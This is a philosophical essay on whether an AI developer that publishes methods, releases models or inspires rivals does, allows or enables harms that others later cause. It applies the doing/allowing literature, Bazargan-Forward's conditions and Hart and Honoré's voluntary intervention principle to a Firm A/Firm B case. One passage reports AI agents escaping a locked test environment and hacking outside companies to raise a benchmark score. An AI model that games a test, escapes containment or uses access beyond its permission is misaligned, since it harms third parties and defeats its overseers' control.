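# Enabling Others' Dangerous AI Progress: When Is It a Way of Doing Harm?

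## What does it mean to enable someone else's dangerous AI progress?

Someone enables a harm when they make it possible or easier, and someone or something else then brings it about. A man who lends a burglar a ladder enables the burglary. The burglar is the intervening agent, the person whose own choice comes between the loan and the theft. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about how responsible the lender is for such a harm. The same question arises for companies that develop AI, because they read one another's papers, build on one another's models and compete for the same customers and investors.

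This question is most pressing for a developer that thinks AI could cause a catastrophe and builds it anyway. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic (alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards). He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned that same week in September 2026 because he was unwilling to contribute to a race between Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

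Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a careful laboratory has to work with the largest models because the most serious safety problems might only appear in systems near human level. It also acknowledges that safety-minded research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Anthropic said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, meaning work that makes models better at tasks of any sort, because it did not want to hasten AI progress.

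In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith stated the worry more bluntly while explaining his move from a grant-making organisation to Anthropic. He argued that frontier AI companies may be bad for the world by default, because they intensify the race, bring powerful AI sooner and may eventually deploy systems that could destroy humanity. He still judged Anthropic a net good, though with less certainty than he would like, because it seemed unusually likely to do useful things that leading companies are well placed to do, such as sharing credible evidence of danger. But a company could do more good than harm overall and still owe something to the people a rival injured with its help.

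One company also cannot easily stop the process by stepping back. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these employees had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all would do better by holding back together. In such a race, every developer enables the others and is also under pressure from them.

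### Four routes

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable built so far. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, with or without permission.

A developer can help others make progress by publishing a technique. A paper that explains how to train a model more cheaply enables its readers to do so, and the authors cannot choose who reads it.

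Releasing a model also supplies means, in a more finished form, since people can misuse a model without understanding how to make one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A developer that keeps its weights private and sells access still runs a risk, because customers can misuse the service and rivals can distil its outputs. Pachocki mentions that OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its model o1-preview partly to prevent distillation, but mainly to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring.

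Inspiring competitors gives them a motive to build something without telling them how. A striking product shows rivals that something is possible and that customers want it. One reader, commenting on a forum post of Anthropic's essay, *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, complained that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up both hype and progress by racing each other, even though both presented themselves as safety-minded. The motive to compete can also lead companies to cut corners. Bueno de Mesquita, discussing a study of AI competition in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, said that firms may support common rules because these ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

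A company can also enable others by attracting capital to the field. Its success can persuade investors to put money into AI generally, and that money buys chips, data centres and staff for careless firms as well as careful ones. The sums are large, with Axios estimating that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the AI story. The successful company contributes resources only in a loose sense, because the money was never its own and the investors decided for themselves where to put it.

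A single launch can supply means, motive and resources at once, as when a company releases an open-weight model with a technical paper and the news alarms its rivals and excites investors. It still helps to distinguish the three, because supplying a method suited to one purpose ties the supplier more closely to that purpose than supplying money, which a firm can spend on almost anything.

### Firm A and Firm B

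Suppose Firm A, which fears a catastrophe and tests its own models carefully, discovers a training method that produces a much more capable model from the same computing power. It publishes the method. Firm B, which is in a hurry and tests little, uses the method to build a model it could not otherwise have built, and sells access to it. Although Firm A wanted none of this, a user of B's model then causes serious harm, say by shutting down the computers of several hospitals.

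The case involves four free choices. Firm A chooses to publish the method when it could have kept it to itself. Firm B chooses to adopt the method, and later to put the model on sale without adequate safeguards. The user then chooses to attack. Two agents therefore intervene between Firm A's publication and the harm to the hospitals. The user intends that harm, whereas Firm B only risks causing it. The law's voluntary intervention principle addresses whether such choices relieve Firm A of responsibility.

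The case starts with a publication, but changing the first step adapts it to the other routes. Firm A might instead release its weights, launch a product that frightens Firm B into hurrying, or do so well that investors looking for a similar company fund Firm B.

A dangerous model can also do harm without a malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. If Firm B's model did harm in that way, the last free human choice before the harm would be Firm B's, not a user's.

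### Doing harm and allowing harm

People do harm when their own action brings it about, and they allow harm when they fail to prevent something they could have prevented and did not start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates doing harm with a person who holds a baby's head under water until it drowns, and allowing harm with a person who sees a baby lying face down in a puddle and walks on when saving it would be easy.

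Intention does not determine whether someone does harm or allows it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh observe that a driver who fatally runs someone over without noticing has killed that person, while someone else may deliberately let a child drown to inherit a fortune. Firm A's good intentions therefore do not settle whether its publication counts as doing harm or allowing it.

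Many moral theories hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, usually on the basis of rights. Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn distinguished negative rights, which are rights against interference, from positive rights, which are rights to aid, and thought negative rights were stronger. Quinn argues from what it takes for a body to belong to someone. If others could rightly injure or kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than that person stood to lose, the sum of gains and losses would decide what could be done to the person, whatever the person wanted. Quinn concludes that the body would then really belong to the community. Howard-Snyder objects that this shows only that some rights must take precedence over others, without showing what is special about negative rights.

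According to agent-centred views, each of us should above all avoid doing wrong ourselves, which is different from minimising the wrongdoing in the world.

Frances Kamm offers a test for anyone who doubts that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a track where five other people stand. If doing harm were no harder to justify, the bystander would be free to turn the trolley or leave it. Kamm thinks it is clear that the bystander must leave it alone.

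Consequentialists deny that killing is in itself worse than letting die. They judge a choice by the state of affairs it produces, and a baby dies whether someone kills it or leaves it to drown in a puddle. James Rachels defended the same conclusion with a well-known example of two men who want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and does not save him. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan replied that one pair of cases cannot support such a general claim, because a factor may matter in some cases and not in others. Quinn answered that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, so two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have been much easier to justify.

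For a consequentialist, then, Firm A's decision depends on comparing the expected outcomes of publishing and not publishing. Anyone who accepts the distinction between doing and allowing harm must first decide which of the two publishing is, and it fits neither well. Firm A acted, unlike the passer-by at the puddle, but others took the remaining steps that led to harm, which is why some philosophers treat enabling as a separate category.

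### When a harm passes through another agent

Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, describes more exactly what it takes for a harm to come from one person through the choice of another. Three conditions have to hold:

1. The enabler's act significantly raises the probability that the intervening agent will voluntarily do something that causes the harm.
2. Without the enabler's act, the intervening agent would not have done it and the harm would not have occurred.
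3. The enabler knows both of these things, or is in a position to know them.

In one of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a car owner lends a car to a driver, knowing that the driver plans to enter an illegal drag race, and the driver then hits a pedestrian. In another, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks property. It is enough that the worker could have foreseen this, even if he didn't.

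How much Firm A's paper raises the probability of harm depends on every step between publication and harm, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose publishing creates a 40% chance that Firm B builds the dangerous model, and such a model brings a 5% chance of a serious attack. If neither could happen without the paper, publishing creates a 2% risk through Firm B, less than the 5% that Firm B imposes by building the model. Bazargan-Forward allows that an enabler can impose more risk than the person enabled, since one act may lead to harm through several people. For example, if twenty firms like B read the paper and acted independently, the chance of at least one attack would be about 33%, although no single firm would impose more than 5%.

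The running case meets the requirement that the harm would not have occurred otherwise, but only because the case is set up so that Firm B could not have built its model without the paper. In practice, another laboratory might have published the same method a month later. Bazargan-Forward deliberately leaves aside cases where a second cause would have produced the harm if the first had not, but such cases may be the norm in a crowded field.

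Firm A has a weaker claim to ignorance than the construction worker. A company that has publicly warned about reckless competitors can hardly claim it couldn't have foreseen one.

Even so, meeting all three conditions does not prove that Firm A acted wrongly, since the method might also have done a great deal of good. Bazargan-Forward concludes only that the enabler has some initial reason to hold back, and that there is some initial basis for holding it partly responsible. Holding the enabler partly responsible does not reduce the intervening agent's responsibility, since one party's blame need not shrink as the other's grows.

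The conditions cover motives as well as means. Bazargan-Forward counts drawing someone's attention to reasons for acting as a way of harming through another agent. Bazargan-Forward suspects that this differs morally from supplying the means, but leaves the difference for later work. Inspiring a rival or drawing investors into the field could therefore qualify, provided that the careless firm would not have gone ahead otherwise. That is much harder to establish when the influence came through the mood of a market than when someone lent a car.

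## Is enabling harm a way of doing it, a way of allowing it, or neither?

Bazargan-Forward's conditions identify the cases in which an enabler contributes to a harm through someone else, but they don't determine whether the enabler has done harm or allowed it. Anyone who thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it will require a stronger justification from Firm A if publishing its method counts as doing harm.

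Philosophers have mostly worked on this question with cases much simpler than an AI race, in which nobody stands between the agent and the victim. Four of them involve a cart on a hill. They go back to examples by Jonathan Bennett, and Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, describe them roughly like this:

- Push: A cart stands at the top of a hill. John pushes it, and it rolls down and injures Tom, who is sitting at the bottom.
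- Stayback: A cart is already rolling towards Tom. John could stop it by putting a rock in its way, but doesn't, and it injures Tom.
- Interpose: A cart starts rolling by accident. Tom could get out of its path, but John puts a rock on the ground, the rock stops Tom, and the cart injures him.
- Remove: A cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it. John takes the rock away, and the cart rolls on and injures Tom.

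Philosophers generally agree that John does harm in Push and allows it in Stayback. They disagree about Remove and Interpose because each has something in common with both of those cases. When John takes the rock away in Remove, he acts, as he does in Push, and Tom would have been fine if John had stayed at home. But the cart was already on its way, as in Stayback, and John never touched it. In Interpose, John doesn't touch the cart either, but he stops Tom from getting away from it.

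If doing and allowing are the only options, Remove has to count as one or the other, and the choice matters. Most people think you may let a stranger's arm break to save your own, but may not break the stranger's arm for the same reason. Suppose John needs the rock to save his own arm. Whether he may take it seems to depend on whether he would be doing harm to Tom or allowing it.

A doctor who switches off a ventilator removes a barrier to harm, since the ventilator was keeping the patient alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Jonathan Schaffer's point that in many guns, too, the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier. Anyone who thinks that removing a barrier is always a way of allowing harm therefore has to explain why people who shoot others have killed them.

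### Removing a barrier

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, distinguished two ways of allowing something to happen. One is forbearing to prevent it, when someone could stop a sequence of events already under way but does not, like a person who leaves a tap leaking. The other is roughly what people mean by enabling, and its basic idea is removing an obstacle that holds events back, such as pulling out a plug so that water flows or opening a door so that an animal gets out. Foot's other example, giving a man money and so allowing him to get back on his feet, looks more like supplying a means than removing an obstacle.

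Foot later asked whether the victims die from "a sequence that we originate or one that we allow to continue" (quoted in Woollard 2024, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*). John originates the sequence in Push. In Stayback and Remove, the cart is already rolling, so John allows the harm in both, even though removing the rock is an action. Interpose is less clear, but Barry and colleagues think Foot could say that John, by trapping Tom, allows the cart to keep rolling.

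However, people can also do harm without starting the sequence that causes it. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, imagines a heavy rock rolling down a tunnel towards a fork, with someone trapped in one branch and nobody in the other. Jones reaches in and pushes the rock towards the trapped person. Jones didn't start the rock rolling and the victim was already in danger, but Jones has clearly killed the victim. Foot came to accept that keeping a sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped is also a way of doing harm. This makes the boundary between doing and allowing harder to find, because giving a slowing cart a second shove keeps it going, and so, in a sense, does removing a rock that would have stopped it. Woollard thinks Foot was right to focus on what belongs to the sequence, but that Foot never fully explained why the shove belongs to it and the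 rock's absence does not.

Warren Quinn argued that people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allow harm when that contribution is a failure to act. John takes away the rock in Remove and puts one down in Interpose, so on this view he does harm in both. Quinn also counted some failures to act as doing harm. If you could stop a train before it hits someone on the track, but you let it run because you want to reach your destination, Quinn thinks you have killed that person, since the train's motion served your purpose.

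Bennett reached the same classification of Remove by counting alternatives. He asked what would have happened if the person had acted in any of the other ways open to them. Almost anything else John could have done in Push, Remove or Interpose would have left Tom unhurt, so Bennett calls John's relevance to the injury positive, which is his term for doing. In Stayback, almost everything John could have done would have left Tom injured, so his relevance is negative. But Bennett didn't think this made John's behaviour in Remove any worse. The number of harmless alternatives someone had seems a poor reason for blaming them more, and Bennett concluded that the distinction has no moral importance of its own. He thought killing usually seems worse than letting die partly because it is usually easier to avoid.

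Bennett's test has some odd results. Frances Howard-Snyder described an assassin, Sassan, who shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to do it if Sassan hesitates. Most of the ways Sassan could have behaved would still have ended in Victor's death, so Bennett seems to have to class the shooting with letting someone die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* mention a possible fix by Woollard, which is to ask whether the relevant fact about Sassan's behaviour would still have held in most of the alternatives. It would not have, because in most of them Sassan doesn't fire.

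Foot counts every case like Remove as allowing harm, and Quinn and Bennett count them all as doing harm. Both answers are hard to accept once the examples vary a little. Suppose an accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away 10% of a client's income to save the people of a starving village, and the client phones to stop the payment. The client has actively removed something that would have prevented the deaths, but seems only to have let the villagers die. Now suppose someone jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has just put up, and an enemy pulls the net away. In this case the enemy seems to have killed the person who jumped.

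Jeff McMahan explains the difference by arguing that a person who withdraws protection merely allows harm if they provided the protection themselves and it either needs more from them to keep working or has not yet started to work. The client cancelled their own payment before it arrived, while the enemy took away a net that someone else had provided. By this standard, John does harm in Remove, assuming that he didn't put the rock there. If he had put it there and taken it back before the cart reached it, he would only have allowed the harm. McMahan has more trouble with a hangman who pulls a lever and drops a condemned man through a trapdoor. If the trapdoor is the hangman's own and he has to keep it available, the criteria may imply that he only let the man die.

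Samuel Rickless defends the simpler view that removing a barrier is always a way of allowing harm. He thinks the enemy's malice distorts our reaction to the burning building. If a passer-by moves the net from under one person to catch five others, moving it no longer seems like killing. Rickless says the hangman does kill, but only because nothing threatened the condemned man until the hangman pulled the lever and started a new sequence. John's case is different because the cart was already coming. If John had no malicious motive, Rickless would say that taking the rock was morally equivalent to failing to put one there.

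It isn't always clear whether a threat already existed. If a cart is at rest on a slope with a rock wedged under its wheel, someone who takes the rock away removes an obstacle and also sets the cart moving. Gravity was already pulling on the cart, much as it pulls on a condemned man before the trapdoor opens.

### A third category

Some philosophers have concluded that there are more than two categories. Matthew Hanser describes cases like Remove as "preventing people from being saved". He thinks they are a separate kind of conduct, although usually no worse than allowing harm. Timothy Hall classes them as denials of resources, and thinks how wrong they are depends largely on who has a right to the resource.

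Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland give the most developed version of this idea in *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, which examines whether rich countries that protect their farmers are killing people abroad, as newspaper columnists had claimed. Barry and Øverland sort cases with two tests.

The first is relevant action, which is present if an explanation of how the person was relevant to the harm refers to something they did. The second is whether a complete causal process, meaning an unbroken sequence of events, links that action to the harm. In simple cases this is a physical process in which energy passes from the agent to the victim, but the energy needn't come from the agent. Barry and Øverland still count the process as complete when someone opens a dam and floods a town, even though the water already had the energy that was released.

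A person who meets both tests does harm, and one who meets neither allows it. Enabling is what remains when there is relevant action but no complete process. The four carts come out as follows:

- In Push, John is relevant because he pushed the cart, and a complete process runs from his hands through the cart to Tom. He does harm.
- In Stayback, he is relevant because of something he didn't do, and no process runs from him to Tom's injury. He allows harm.
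- In Interpose, he is relevant because he put down a rock. The rock stopped Tom, but the cart caused the injury, and nothing John did set it moving. He enables harm.
- In Remove, he is relevant because he took the rock away. A process may run from his hands to the rock and to whatever the rock lands on, but none runs from him through the cart to Tom. He enables harm.

Barry and Øverland think the third category makes a moral difference because an enabler's victim, like the victim of someone who does harm, would usually have been fine if that person had not been there. Tom can make that complaint against John in Remove but not in Stayback, where the cart would have hit him whether or not John existed. Harms to which more people contribute than necessary are an exception, since removing one contributor would change nothing.

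Barry and Øverland argue that enabling harm falls between doing and allowing it, using cases that vary what a person could save by acting. Suppose a cart is about to crush your leg and you have one rock. You may use it to protect your leg, even if you then can't save Sue from a second cart. But suppose the rock is already in place and is going to stop Sue's cart. Barry and Øverland think it is plainly wrong to take it to protect your leg, though perhaps not as wrong as saving your leg by dropping the rock on somebody's head. In other cases, enabling harm seems easier to justify than doing it. If an obstacle is about to stop a car with one person in it from going over a cliff, they think you may move it to save two people in another car, but that you may not start something that kills one person to save two.

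Not everyone shares these intuitions. Woollard doesn't find it plainly wrong to take the rock that protects Sue. Barry and Øverland also accept that some enabling needs little excuse. If Sue ducks to avoid a bullet and it hits Bill behind her, she has removed herself as an obstacle between Bill and the bullet, but few people would say she had to stand still.

### Energy and ownership

Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, agrees with much of this but finds both tests underspecified. She worries about the test of relevant action because people are usually doing something while they fail to do something else. A parent who is late to collect the children may have been playing with a puppy, but the children are waiting because the parent didn't come. Barry and Øverland need a way to identify the relevant fact about a person's behaviour and to tell whether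 it is a fact about doing something.

She also asks what transferring and releasing energy have in common, and what else might count as a complete process. A registrar can marry two people by pronouncing them married, and a bank transfer or a new law can also be part of an unbroken sequence of events. Tracing the energy would be a strange way to explain these cases. This matters for Firm A because a published paper affects the world through what its readers learn from it.

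Woollard's main counterexample concerns ownership. Victor is trapped on a slope with a boulder rolling towards him, and a parked car would stop it. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard thinks Bob has done harm if the car is Victor's, but if it is Bob's own, he has enabled harm, which Woollard counts as a way of allowing it. If a snake has bitten Bob and he will die unless he drives to a hospital at once, Woollard thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's.

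Woollard's explanation depends on which facts can form part of a harmful sequence. As Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, summarises it, positive facts can, such as the fact that a car rolled down a slope. Negative facts, such as the absence of a rock to stop it, usually can't, unless they go against our normal expectations or the missing barrier belonged to the victim. Blair objects that this makes too much depend on what is normal. If a woman removes the brake cable from her car to punish thieves, and a thief crashes and dies, she seems to have done harm. But if everyone in her neighbourhood does the same, Woollard's account seems to imply that she only allowed it, and it is hard to see how a custom could make that difference.

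Barry (2019) replies in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* that Bob enables harm whichever car he takes. Barry agrees that taking Victor's car is worse, because it violates his property rights and because Bob would give up less by leaving it where it is. But two acts can belong to the same category and differ greatly in how wrong they are. Letting someone die when you could easily save them is far worse than doing so when saving them would mean losing both legs, yet both are cases of allowing. Barry also thinks that the distinction is meant to help philosophers make moral judgements, so they should be able to draw it before making those judgements, which they can't do if they must first decide who owns the barrier.

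Barry and Woollard both think that enabling harm is generally harder to justify than standing by and easier to justify than doing harm, so some of their dispute is about how to use the word "allow". Barry has a good reason for keeping enabling separate: unlike a bystander, an enabler leaves the victim worse off than if the enabler had been absent. But Woollard's question about what makes a causal process complete is serious, and it becomes more pressing when the process runs through papers, contracts and decisions.

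### How people judge the carts

Philosophers' intuitions about carts may reflect the theories they already hold. Barry and colleagues therefore put the four cases to people recruited through MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran three experiments, each with 240 new participants from the United States. Each participant read one case in one of two versions, so 30 people read each of the eight combinations in each experiment. In the culpable version, John knows that Tom will be injured and could avoid it without much sacrifice. In the innocent version, he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to.

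The first group had to say whether John did harm or allowed it. The second group could also choose "enabling harm". The third group rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| Case and version | Chose "allowing" (two options) | Chose "enabling" (three options) | Should compensate (mean, 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, culpable | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Push, innocent | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
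| Interpose, culpable | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose, innocent | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove, culpable | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove, innocent | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Stayback, culpable | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stayback, innocent | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |

When participants could choose only "doing" or "allowing", they disagreed about Interpose and Remove, much as philosophers do. When "enabling" was added as a third option, it became the most common answer for both. The result is convincing for Interpose but weak for the culpable version of Remove, where 11 people chose enabling, 10 chose doing and 9 chose allowing, which is close to what random choices would produce.

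The innocent version of Push is a bigger problem, because 53% of participants called it enabling, while hardly any philosopher doubts that John does harm in Push, whatever he knows. Some participants may have used the word to mean that John was involved but not at fault. Barry and Øverland later argued that judgements about clear cases like Push don't change with what the agent knew. The first experiment counts against this, because the share who said that John allowed the harm in Push rose from 17% to 43% when he was innocent.

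The compensation ratings are better evidence, because participants didn't have to decide what "enabling" means. When John knew what would happen, participants thought he owed about as much for putting down or removing a rock as for pushing the cart, and clearly more than for failing to stop it. When he didn't know, the ratings for putting down or removing a rock fell to the level for failing to stop the cart, while the rating for pushing it stayed much higher. So participants judged culpable enablers like people who do harm, and innocent ones like bystanders. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small differences. People might also judge blame or punishment differently from compensation.

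If people judge AI companies in the same way, what Firm A knew when it published matters a great deal. But neither version of John is quite like Firm A. The culpable John knows for certain that Tom will be injured and has almost nothing to lose by leaving the rock alone. Firm A knows only that there is a risk, and keeping the method secret has downsides for the firm and for people who would have used the method well. Also, in all four cases, only a rolling cart connects John to Tom's injury, and nobody else makes a choice in between. The experiments therefore don't show whether people would still judge a knowing enabler so harshly if a reckless company and a criminal had each made a choice before the harm occurred.

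### Classifying Firm A's publication

Applying these theories to Firm A takes some interpretation, because most of them are about removing barriers and Firm A did not obviously remove one. The closest thing to a barrier in this case is Firm B's ignorance of the method.

For Foot, the answer depends on whether the dangerous sequence had already begun. Firm B was already in a hurry and tested little. If ignorance was all that held it back, Firm A removed an obstacle and so allowed the harm. But Firm B couldn't have built this model without the paper, so one could equally say that the threat to the hospitals began with publication, in which case Firm A did harm. Rickless has to choose between the same two descriptions.

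Quinn would probably say that Firm A did harm, because its most direct contribution was an action. Bennett would agree, since almost anything else Firm A could have done would have left the hospitals safe. Bennett's answer would change if another laboratory had been about to publish the same method, since Firm A would then be in Sassan's position.

McMahan's criteria point the other way. The secret was Firm A's own, and keeping it took continuing effort, because the company had to control who could see its work. If secrecy was protection that Firm A provided, then ending it only allowed the harm, like cancelling the payment to the village. But it is strange to describe the secrecy this way, because Firm A discovered the method that people needed protection from, whereas the client didn't create the famine.

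Woollard's account could support either answer. Firm A owned the secret, so publishing it looks a bit like Bob driving away in his own car. But the paper Firm A published, Firm B's model and the attack are all positive facts, and Woollard thinks a person does harm when a chain of such facts leads from their behaviour to the victim. Whether Firm A does harm would then depend on whether the choices of Firm B and the user break the chain.

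Barry and Øverland's category of enabling harm seems to fit best. Firm A is relevant because of something it did, and other people carried out the steps that led to the harm. Barry and Øverland similarly say that a country that sells weapons to a violent regime enables harm, while the regime does the harm. But their two tests don't explain why a person's decision should interrupt a causal process when a rolling cart does not.

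Firm A's conduct could be serious even if it only enabled harm. Barry and Øverland think that reasons against enabling harm can become stronger when the harm comes about through other people's harmful actions. They argue that you may not hand a loaded gun to someone you have good reason to suspect will murder an innocent person, even if this is the only way to save your own life. But you may decline to stop that person from getting a gun if you would die stopping them. Barry describes knowingly giving others the means to do harm as a particularly problematic way of contributing to it.

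They extend this to people who only help someone else obtain the means to do harm. If you buy oil from a regime that you know will spend the money on terrorising its citizens, you haven't supplied the weapons, but they think you can't justify the purchase on the grounds that you would lose a limb by refusing. Subsidies and tariffs are usually different, because they affect people abroad through market incentives and don't ordinarily give anyone the means to hurt others.

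Publishing a training method falls somewhere between handing over the gun and providing the subsidy. The method helps build powerful models, most of which will never be used to attack a hospital, and Firm B also needs computers, staff and money. Firm A would be most like the person who hands over the gun if the method were useful mainly for attacks, or if Firm A knew that a particular reader was planning one. If Firm A only launched a successful product and rivals hurried to compete, its influence would be more like a subsidy's.

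## Does another person's free choice reduce the enabler's responsibility?

Firm B decided to sell a poorly tested model after Firm A's paper came out, and a user decided to use that model in the attack that harmed the hospitals. Many people feel that choices like these shift responsibility away from whoever acted earlier, but that a rolling cart or a gust of wind would not. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré turned this feeling into a rule in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959).

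Under their voluntary intervention principle, as Bazargan-Forward quotes it, one person is normally not criminally responsible for a harm if a second person intends it or recklessly risks it. The second person must act freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the situation, and must not be working with the first.

The user in the running case acted freely, knew what the model could do and meant to do harm. Under the principle, then, neither Firm A nor Firm B is responsible, since neither was working with the user. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who defended the same idea, held that responsibility falls only on "the final wielder of human autonomy" and any accomplices. But it is hard to believe that Firm B, which sold a dangerous product without adequate safeguards, bears no responsibility. The word "normally" allows exceptions, but Hart and Honoré then need a reason for the rule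 that also explains when it doesn't apply.

### Why a choice might break the chain

Michael Moore explains Hart and Honoré's reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Any event has a huge number of necessary conditions. A house fire needs oxygen as well as an arsonist, but nobody calls the oxygen the cause. Hart and Honoré thought that only voluntary human acts and abnormal coincidences stand out from the background as causes, and that when one of these occurs, everything before it becomes background. On this view, once the user attacks, Firm A's paper is a background condition like the oxygen.

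This is partly a claim about how people ordinarily judge. Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that experimental psychology supports Hart and Honoré's emphasis on choice and abnormality. But people may judge this way without good reason.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) traces the principle to a theory of action on which either a person's own will or someone else's controls what they do, but never both. If the user's will controlled the attack, the attack was the user's alone. Williams meant this as a rule for assigning responsibility. He said it wasn't a scientific theory, because scientists study the causes of human behaviour. Scientific findings therefore can't refute the rule, but it still needs a moral defence.

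The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that an act can be both voluntary and caused by another person. He saw nothing mysterious in this, since people prompt one another's actions all the time. If you tell a friend that a bakery is giving away bread and she goes there, she goes freely but also because of what you said.

The either-or is even less convincing when the enabler supplies means. Even if nothing Firm A did caused Firm B's decision to hurry, Firm B couldn't have produced the model without the method Firm A supplied, just as a burglar can't get through an upstairs window without a ladder.

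Moore objects that causation fades out gradually as well as breaking off suddenly. Julius Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may be a necessary condition of someone reading Moore's article today, but Caesar's responsibility for that faded out long ago, without any single choice ending it. Hart and Honoré's account covers only the sudden breaks. If causal contribution comes in degrees, it is natural to ask how much Firm A's paper contributed, as well as whether someone's later choice cut off its contribution.

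Michael Zimmerman's argument about luck raises a similar doubt. He holds that luck can affect how many things a person is responsible for, but not how blameworthy the person is. Once the paper is out, Firm A no longer controls who uses it or how. On his view, Firm B's choice could determine whether Firm A has an attack to answer for, but it couldn't make Firm A's decision to publish any better or worse.

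### The father and the car keys

In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) describes a father who gives his son the car keys to go and buy petrol. The father knows that the boy has barely learned to drive and takes wild risks. The son goes for a joyride, drives recklessly and kills someone. Kadish expects most people to blame the father, but to blame the son more.

Kadish thinks this is because people see human actions as different from everything else in nature, in that they cause things but are not themselves caused. So it matters to people whether a harm came about through someone else's action. Kadish accepts that this view is deeply held, and suspects that it is a product of evolution, like the urge for retribution. But he calls its origin "a bit mysterious" and says he doesn't find the view rationally convincing.

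He also connects it with individualism, the belief that people should be free to act within the law without having to consider what wrongs others might commit. This at least offers a moral reason for the rule. It seems unfair that Firm A should have to keep quiet because Firm B won't test its models properly, as it ought to.

Hurd (2002), in *Is It Wrong to Do Right When Others Do Wrong?*, asks whether an act that would be harmless if everyone else behaved well becomes wrong because someone else is going to behave badly. The paper is a critique of American tort law, under which injured people claim compensation. Legal theorists had been trying to explain and justify that law without relying on utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much good they do overall. The question is easy for utilitarians, because they treat predictable wrongdoing in the same way as predictable bad weather. It is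 harder for people who think that each of us is responsible mainly for our own conduct.

Kadish mentions a mother who leaves her baby alone with a boyfriend she knows has beaten the child before. The baby would have been safe if the boyfriend had behaved as he should, but nobody thinks the mother was entitled to rely on that. Individualism may explain why people needn't worry about every remote possibility of someone else's wrongdoing, but not why they could ignore a serious danger they know about.

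### Lower probability

A more modest explanation is that the father created less risk than the son. Handing over the keys could lead to a death only if the son then drove recklessly, so the chance that he would do so must be multiplied by the chance that his reckless driving would kill someone, as with Firm A and Firm B.

Bazargan-Forward argues that if the enabler raises the probability of the later agent's act by *p*, and that act raises the probability of harm by *q*, the enabler creates a risk of *p* × *q*. This is smaller than *q* unless the later act is certain to follow. Imposing a smaller risk is usually less bad, so the enabler usually does less wrong than the later agent, and we don't need a special theory about free choice to explain this.

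Kadish objects that people don't seem to reason like this about natural events. Suppose someone drives over a mountain road in winter, knowing that the car has bald tyres and bad brakes, then skids and kills a hitchhiker. The death depended on a sudden rainstorm, a drop in temperature that froze the rain, and the hitchhiker being at the roadside. It was less probable because it depended on all of these, but Kadish doesn't think that makes the driver less culpable.

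This comparison isn't quite fair. The driver could also have hit another car or gone over the edge, so an accident of some kind wasn't unlikely, even though that exact one was. People might well blame the driver less if the tyres had been dangerous only in the rare event that it rained, froze and someone was standing there. Kadish himself accepts that the harm becomes less probable with each further person whose choice it depends on, until the risk is too small for the enabler to count as reckless.

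Bazargan-Forward has a different objection, which is that the enabler's risk isn't always the smaller one. Suppose Ann does something that creates a 95% chance that Cara will act dangerously, and a 5% chance that Ben will do so instead. If Cara acts, the chance of harm is 95%, but if Ben acts, it is only 5%. Ann's risks are:

- through Cara, 95% × 95% = 90.25%;
- through Ben, 5% × 5% = 0.25% (Bazargan-Forward's paper prints 0.0025%, which is a slip).

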